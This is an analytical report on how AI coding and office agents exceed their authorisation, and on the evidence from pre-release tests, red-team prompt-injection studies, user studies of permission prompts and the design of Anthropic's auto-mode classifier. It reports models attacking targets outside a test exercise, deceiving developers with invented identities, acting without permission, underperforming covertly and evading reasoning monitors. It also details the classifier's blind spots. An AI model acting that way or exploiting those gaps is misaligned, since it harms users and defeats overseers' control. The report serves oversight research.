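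A model that never misbehaves in one provocative test can still misbehave in a similar one. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI published these results alongside its own and acknowledged that the honeypot result is only limited evidence about other tasks.

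Astra often tried to ask for permission in these simulations (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, Astra recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated. At launch, OpenAI had said that Astra makes sensible assumptions when a user doesn't reply, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. Astra's behaviour in the institute's simulations is a fairly direct counterexample, unless it acted this way because it had realised it was in a simulation.

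Anthropic's rate for Fable 5.1 is per completion, and a long task may contain hundreds of completions. At a rate below 0.01%, the chance that the model works around a safety check at least once in a 200-completion task is at most about 2%. The rate includes only cases the monitor caught. OpenAI's 0.063% refers to the last turn of a task, so the two rates can't be compared to determine which company's model oversteps less.

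### Who chooses the tests

A developer's choice of test can change which model looks safest. OpenAI tested its own models and Anthropic's on an internal computer-use benchmark, with the same generic harness and without product safeguards. Astra had misaligned outcomes in 2.4% of cases, Fable 5.1 in 9.5%, Opus 5 in 11.5%, Fable 5 in 18.3% and Sol in 22.0%. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that in its own tests, Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models.

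Both results could be true without either company having cheated. Developers test for the faults they know about, and train against the same ones. OpenAI says it built the Auto-review and warnings tests after Astra's training had finished and didn't train the model on honeypots, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training. The tests therefore measure whether the effects of that training carry over to other settings that OpenAI thought of.

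A large improvement over Sol is also easier to achieve than one over Opus 5, because Sol had the worst rate of the five models on OpenAI's benchmark. Yet Sol had the lowest rate of overstepping of the four models tested in AuthorizationBench, so a model's rank evidently depends on which situations the testers include.

Outside benchmarks help only if everyone uses them in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both report prompt injection results from Gray Swan, a security firm. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against OpenAI's Astra and 1.0% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's safeguards redirected 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to another model, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its own safeguards enabled.

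Developers have also tended to add tests after something goes wrong. OpenAI added its honeypot after the Hugging Face break-in, and the UK institute based its exercise on recent attacks by models on real open-source projects. Anthropic acknowledges that its recent incidents were discovered by external evaluators rather than by its own tests. In one incident, a partner had let Fable 5.1 submit code to a compiler outside its sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it shouldn't have had access to. A search of earlier records showed that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the evaluation.

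After that year's incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also lists gaps in its automated audit, which has few multi-agent scenarios and few very long tasks, although most of the work that developers now advertise for agents is of these kinds.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it realises it is being tested, so developers check its written reasoning for signs of this awareness. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records. When a judge model was shown a simulated run by Astra next to the original, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When OpenAI excluded every task in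 which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

Astra recognised tests much more often in more artificial scenarios. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one scenario, it falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised the tests so often and the evaluators had so little time.

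A model might behave well in a test because it suspects a trap, then act differently in real use. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises this concern about the honeypot test, in which Sol reasoned about how it was being graded in nearly every run.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in breaking a rule. Sol sometimes reasoned about how OpenAI had built the honeypot, and it still attacked in about half of the runs. Astra often considered that the UK institute's environment might be simulated, and occasionally identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was correctly convinced of this, the 12% rate would be weak evidence of how it would behave on a real network. However, the institute points out that other developers' models have wrongly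 called parts of a real environment simulated just before going out of scope. A model that breaks rules only when it thinks nothing is real could therefore still break them in a real environment. The institute is running further experiments on how much this belief affects Astra.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Anthropic found cases of this by examining Mythos 5.1's internal activity. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such unstated awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI left out the runs in which a model mentioned a test, but this can't correct for runs in which the model recognised the test and didn't mention it.

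### Written reasoning as evidence

OpenAI's monitor also relies on written reasoning to judge misconduct, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Some of the fall in serious flags, from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra, could therefore come from missed cases. For missed cases to explain the whole fall, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch a serious case in Astra as in Sol (34/73 ≈ 47%). That would be a very large drop, so Astra probably did overstep less, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

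Several abilities make Astra harder to monitor. It can complete many more tasks than its predecessors without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes. Telling it that a monitor reads its reasoning can make it write much less, which occasionally lets it escape a monitor that sees only the reasoning. When OpenAI asked it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need long reasoning should remain easier to monitor.

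Most of these experiments measured how well Astra can evade monitoring when asked, not whether it is inclined to do so. Covert evasion could also undermine a test of inclination. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by the news site Transformer, that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, told others he was very worried that the model was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked.

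Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing a side task undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor.

Unauthorised deletions and payments are easier to detect than deliberate underperformance, because they leave a record outside the model's reasoning. A monitor with access to only the conversation and the tool calls can compare an action with what the user requested, and OpenAI expects this to be enough to detect many highly destructive actions. Such a monitor is less useful for finding out why the model acted, which the developer needs to know to correct the training.

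## Experiments on human approval and automated permission checks

Pre-release tests measure how often a model attempts something its user didn't authorise. Whether an attempt succeeds also depends on the protections around the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides these into supervision, where a person or another model judges each action, and containment, which restricts what any action can reach. Five common limits would each have a different effect on the agent that tried to delete remote branches after a request to "clean up old branches".

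| Limit | How it works | Effect on the branch deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The harness pauses and asks the user to approve one action | The user reads the command and allows or refuses it |
| Permission rule | The user or organisation decides in advance to allow, ask about or deny a type of action | A rule against remote deletions stops it without a question |
| Automated review | A second model compares the action with the user's request | The reviewer blocks it because the request was vague and the action irreversible |
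| Least privilege | The agent gets only the access its task needs | The server refuses, because the agent's account can't delete branches |
| Sandbox | The agent runs in an isolated environment | The command can't reach the server |

Products combine these limits. In Claude Code, for example, a deny rule blocks an action in every mode, and a company can share one set of rules with all its developers. Approval prompts and automated review work only if a person or a model recognises the problem. Least privilege and sandboxes work even if neither does, but they don't block unauthorised actions within the access they allow.

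### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who have seen many permission prompts to approve them without reading them. The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 to 2013 which found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Agents add a difficulty, because an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a command that deletes every branch matching a pattern doesn't show whose branches they are.

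Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August announcement put the figure at 97%. Most prompts are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

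Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to pre-approve some shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

An outside study, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and concluded that problems with user review had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. A few reports involved both problems. The reports can't show how often agents damage files, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing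 went wrong.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long record of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than staff's trust in the agent. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, which is often more useful than the command's exact wording.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier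 in auto mode, the model that reviews actions in the user's place.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other figures in the table are derived from these by subtraction.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
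|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), which is 800 more than the testers alone and 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only those 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if the two had made their mistakes independently, so the commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people as well.

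People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline affects when a question is worth asking. In the earlier example of an agent about to delete a folder, the expected loss was 24 minutes of work, and a question took two minutes of the user's time. Asking a user who catches 17% of mistakes would save about four minutes on average, so the question is worthwhile early in the session. By the end, when the user catches only 5%, it would save just over one minute, which is less time than it takes.

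*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses modelling to argue that a system that sends more actions to a human reviewer can be less safe than one that sends fewer. The testers' results show how this could happen. If a filter removes so many routine prompts that a dangerous command appears early in the session instead of after 50 others, the user's chance of stopping it rises from 5% to 17%. Even if the filter wrongly approved 70% of dangerous commands, the user would still stop about as many as before, since 17% of the remaining 30% is about 5% of the total.

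That calculation assumes the number of prompts caused the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the difference.

The setting also limits what the study can show about ordinary work. The testers would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed the code. Programmers working on their own projects have more reason to be careful and know which files matter. But they usually aren't being evaluated, and they may see far more prompts in a week than a tester saw in one session.

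Anthropic was also testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result. It hasn't published the commands, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. That figure matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The study is good evidence that the classifier recognises plainly dangerous commands better than people who approve requests out of habit, but it is weaker evidence about actions that are dangerous only because the user didn't want them.

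Companies could run a similar test on their own staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether its overseer catches them. Doing this in a company's real projects, with the planted commands disabled, would avoid the problem of an artificial codebase.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. Anthropic describes three tiers:

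1. **Safe tools and user rules.** Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with anything the user has specifically pre-approved. Auto mode sets aside pre-approvals so broad that they would let almost any command run.
2. **Edits inside the project.** Claude can write and change files in the project folder without review, because the user can inspect the changes afterwards through version control.
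3. **Everything else.** The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, outside services, the creation of subagents and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it would block the action, it processes the same information again, this time writing out its reasoning, and the second answer is final. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one adds little overhead.

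At both stages the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's messages or the results of its tools. Claude's arguments that an action is safe therefore can't influence the classifier, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it directly. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier now also receives the project's file of standing instructions, and no longer receives simple lookups such as file searches.

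Because this information was hidden, the classifier couldn't tell in the "cancel my job" case, for example, whether Claude had found the job's name in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic showed the classifier everything, it did worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because Claude's account of events influenced it. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

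A separate check scans what Claude reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to redirect Claude. The classifier also reviews any task Claude hands to a subagent. It does this at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user said. Inside the subagent, Claude's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so an unauthorised task would look authorised.

The classifier blocks many actions by default, including deploying to production, mass deletion in cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", even for actions it would normally allow. Only the user can lift such a limit, even if Claude judges that a condition for lifting it has been met. But the classifier rereads the limit from the session's history at every check, so it can lose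 the limit when Claude Code condenses a long history. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. In unattended runs, where no user can answer prompts, the March version of auto mode stopped the run at either limit. By September, according to the documentation, Claude Code instead refused the action and let Claude continue. An unattended agent can therefore keep attempting blocked actions without being stopped, so the classifier has to judge every attempt correctly.

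### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first set contained ordinary tool calls by its employees. The second contained real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, and the third contained artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| Measure | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
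| Benign actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, which would otherwise interrupt the agent roughly once every 12 actions. But it also more than doubles the number of overeager actions that get through. Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but if it blocked too much, some users would go back to skipping the checks.

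The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to miss the same actions, as they did in the tester study, the miss rate for all overeager actions could be higher.

In the earlier example, an agent without a check had a 39% chance of overstepping at least once in 100 decisions. If a classifier checks the agent and misses 17% of attempts, the chance falls to about 8%, with a range of 5% to 14% based on the interval for the miss rate.

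In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly determined that the user had agreed to the action. In one example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites history on the server. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to prevent this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

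These misses are errors in judging what the user authorised, which agents also find hard when instructions are vague. A second model that checks permissions can't recover information the user never gave. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites an independent stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

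Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backwards for people who read every permission prompt carefully, and recommends that they keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview on the Team plan. Anthropic published the design on 25 March 2026 and announced the new default on 7 August. The change reached the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, and *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported it that day. The version that extended it to other plans was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it.

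Anthropic then extended the default beyond programming. On 22 October it said that new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans would start in auto mode from the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. The published safety data come only from Claude Code, whose users mostly understand shell commands and can often undo a mistake through version control. Someone who uses Claude to handle email has neither advantage. The tester study's case for automated review might be even stronger for people who can't read the commands, but the study doesn't show how well the classifier judges a message to a client.

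### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

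Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or higher for severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag one mode more readily than the other. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Anthropic's percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Auto mode has the lower overall rate of harmful sessions only if its sessions are flagged less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often each mode's sessions are flagged.

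The groups may also have had different kinds of users. Auto mode was optional in May and June, and its users may have chosen it for tasks where little could go wrong. Programmers working on production databases had good reason to stay with manual approval, and their mistakes would score higher. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

In most of the manual sessions, the user presumably had a chance to refuse the harmful action, either at a prompt or when writing a rule that allowed it. Manual approval therefore failed to prevent some serious harm in people's own projects, as well as in the tester study's artificial one.

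### Tests with deliberate attacks

Auto mode also has to resist prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 scenarios, each run 10 times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

| Model and product | Automated review on | Automated review off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
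| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each model faced 720. That is too few to show how much the classifier contributed, and most of the protection came from the models themselves. The Codex results are better evidence on automated review, because OpenAI's reviewer prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

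The comparison between companies is less reliable. Anthropic paid for the test, and both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the attacks were new to all the tested models.

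Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, examined the classifier more directly. Over two weeks it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had got through. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

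That improvement on unseen attacks suggests Anthropic did more than patch individual examples. The 7% doesn't predict how often auto mode fails in normal use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find its weaknesses. It is also lower than the 17% for real overeager actions, although those involved no attacker. An attack is usually unrelated to the user's request, while an overeager action is often close to it.

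### Rules that users write in advance

People could avoid both constant prompts and relying on a model's judgement by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of these. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

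One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the person. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. All other actions went ahead automatically.

| Measure | Approves every action | Model refers some actions | Writes rules first |
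|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions.

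Participants seldom used their rules to allow or forbid actions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, "allow" rules permitted 15, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. Yan concludes that "ask" only postpones the decision, so it is not the cautious middle option it appears to be.

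Some participants had good reason to choose it, since a "never" rule on spending would have prevented the assistant from booking the airport ride they wanted. But both actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything participants wanted, yet only 10 of the 35 chose one. Participants didn't know what would come up that day and may have wanted to keep their options open.

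Participants' stated preferences also predicted their later decisions poorly. Before the task, they said what they would want in eight similar situations. When they had answered "never" but then written an "ask" rule, they approved the overreach action in 24 of 56 cases.

In the second group, the model detected all 7 overreach actions and referred them to the person, but people approved 46% of them. Detection protects the user only if something then stops the action. Claude Code's auto mode initially returns a blocked action to Claude instead of the user. This avoids the weakness in human approval, but it means auto mode sometimes refuses what the user wanted.

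Yan's participants still refused far more unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language that named the recipient or the price, and 7 of the 18 actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to find one bad shell command among many good ones. Having fewer prompts that were easier to read may well explain much of the difference, though the studies also differed in their participants and in what counted as a mistake.

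The simulated day involved no real money or messages, so approving an action carried no risk. Some of the overreach was arguably welcome. Between 84% and 100% of those asked approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, people approved 32% of the remaining overreach in the group that saw every action, 40% in the model-assisted group and 61% in the group with rules, which is the same ranking as before. Yan added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment had ended, but the original sample gave a similar result. The approval rates are harder to compare because the group with rules saw an overreach action only if they had written an "ask" rule for it, and people who wrote "never" may have been the most likely to refuse.

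Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a company that judged its permission system by asking users whether they felt in control would not have found out how much overreach got through.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

An agent can't misuse something it has no access to, even if the user is tired or the classifier is wrong. At Anthropic, an employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Under least privilege, Claude's account wouldn't have had permission to grant that role, so the outcome wouldn't have depended on the classifier.

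Access can be limited to a single branch. When Claude Code runs on the web, Anthropic keeps the user's real GitHub credential outside the agent's sandbox. Claude's requests go through a separate program, which attaches the credential only if a push is going to the branch set for that session. A request affecting any other branch fails this check, regardless of what the user meant by "old".

Sandboxes apply the same idea to a whole computer. Claude Code's optional sandbox lets the agent write inside the project folder but denies it network access by default. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't affect anything important. That figure measures convenience, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for how much harm the sandbox prevented.

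Anthropic chose a stricter boundary for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has selected, and passwords stay outside it. Anthropic reasoned that office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands, so a boundary that depends on their approval would protect them poorly. However, employers' security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so employers have to rely on logs exported afterwards.

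Independent researchers have designed many such systems, but the evidence of how well they work is weaker than the argument for them. Among those Yan describes, Progent sets rules for which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, AgentBound gives each set of tools a list of permissions like a phone app's, and MiniScope works out the narrowest permissions from those an online service already offers. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a harness in which the model can only propose actions and the host application authorises them. They state that it does not formally guarantee safety, and present it as a way to make an agent's permissions and actions easier to inspect.

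One practical obstacle is deciding what each tool can do. Yan built a program in which a language model reads a tool's description and sorts the tool into categories such as deleting or spending. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on these labels failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the model classified the ten most difficult tools again, it gave half of them different action labels. Yan concludes that such a program can help set up permissions but isn't reliable enough to enforce them on its own.

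Narrow access also takes time to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability an agent needs. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance for this reason. Users who find the restrictions too tight may turn them off, as many have done with permission prompts.

An agent can still do damage inside a well-configured boundary. The agents that deleted a company's credentials in Qu and colleagues' experiment had permission to change that folder, so a sandbox around it would not have stopped them. Cowork has a more precise setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. That setting would have blocked the deletion whether or not the agent understood what the file was for, although the agent could still have overwritten the file.

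## What the use of deployed agents shows

To estimate how often agents exceed their authorisation in ordinary use, a researcher needs a count of oversteps and a count of the sessions in which one could have occurred. Developers have the session counts but publish little about oversteps. Collections of user complaints describe many oversteps but lack session counts, so they can show that a kind of failure exists but not how common it is.

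### Longer turns and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, draws on Claude Code sessions and on tool calls made through Anthropic's API. Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions, but almost all of them are programming. The API calls come from thousands of customers' agents, which do more varied work, but Anthropic can't link the calls into sessions. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records and Anthropic's staff didn't read them.

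A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and changed little, while the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

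From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users changed the mix of sessions and that people returning from holiday moved from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Turn length is a rough measure of how much autonomy people grant, because it also depends on how fast the model runs and how much work the model gives to subagents.

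Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they get, based partly on its own staff's use of Claude. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But success here means finishing the task. In AuthorizationBench, agents exceeded their authority about as often in runs they completed as in runs they didn't, so a higher success rate is little evidence that Claude stayed within its authority.

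Users also approved fewer actions individually as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

These two changes are consistent with each other. A user who approves every action can stop Claude at each prompt and seldom needs to interrupt it, while a user who has turned the prompts off can stop it partway only by interrupting. Anthropic therefore thinks experienced users still oversee Claude, but now do so by watching the work and stepping in rather than by approving each action.

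Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures also compare accounts of different ages, so they partly reflect who keeps using the product. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been more willing to trust Claude from the start.

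The higher interruption rate among experienced users is good evidence that they steer the agent, but not that they catch it exceeding its authority. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically that Claude had exceeded its authority, although some of the corrections may have been about that.

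### What users mean by repeated approval

A log of approvals doesn't record why people approved. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they handle permission requests. They grouped the answers into themes, then surveyed 115 other practitioners to check how widely each theme applied, and 107 of them answered the questions on permissions. The researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts, Reddit and professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

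Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true figure is higher. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

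These people often approved a command only because they wanted to get on with the work. Others had better reasons. Some had come to trust a particular tool, and some paid less attention because the agent was working in a sandbox. A few gave blanket approval but kept certain credentials, commands or code off-limits. Among respondents, 61.7% would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it root access, which means full control of the computer.

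The researchers advise tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who has approved 50 file edits hasn't agreed to a deletion, and may not have read the last 20 edits.

People's reports of their own care are weak evidence of what they do. Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, but Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Claude Code users approve at least 93% of prompts. These figures don't strictly conflict, because someone can read a command carefully without recognising that it is dangerous. The survey does support Anthropic's account of how oversight changes, since 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary and 52.3% said they check its work afterwards.

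### When Claude stops to ask

Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. In Anthropic's data, it did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as a planning mode may account for some of the stops.

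| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in nine of Claude's stops was to get approval for an action. The requests for credentials are encouraging compared with Anthropic's later login-screen test, in which every Claude model tried to guess or obtain credentials in every run. Part of the difference may be that someone in an interactive session can supply a password. The table can't include the questions Claude should have asked but didn't, which matter most for authorisation.

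### Risky and irreversible actions

Anthropic had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of 998,481 tool calls made through its API. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of all calls, 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. These figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes saw a person in the record when nobody was actively steering the agent.

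The 0.8% is a share of individual calls, not of tasks. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 calls per task would take an average of 0.8 irreversible actions per task. Many of those would be what the user wanted, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent can also overstep in ways that are easy to undo. The figure is therefore neither an estimate of how often agents exceed their authority nor an upper limit on it.

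The riskiest group of actions, planting disguised backdoors to steal access keys, averaged 6.0 on the ten-point scale. Anthropic thinks many actions of this kind were security tests, but it can't tell a simulated theft or trade from a real one. To protect privacy, Anthropic also removes any group of actions that too few customers perform, so a dangerous use at a single company wouldn't appear in the results.

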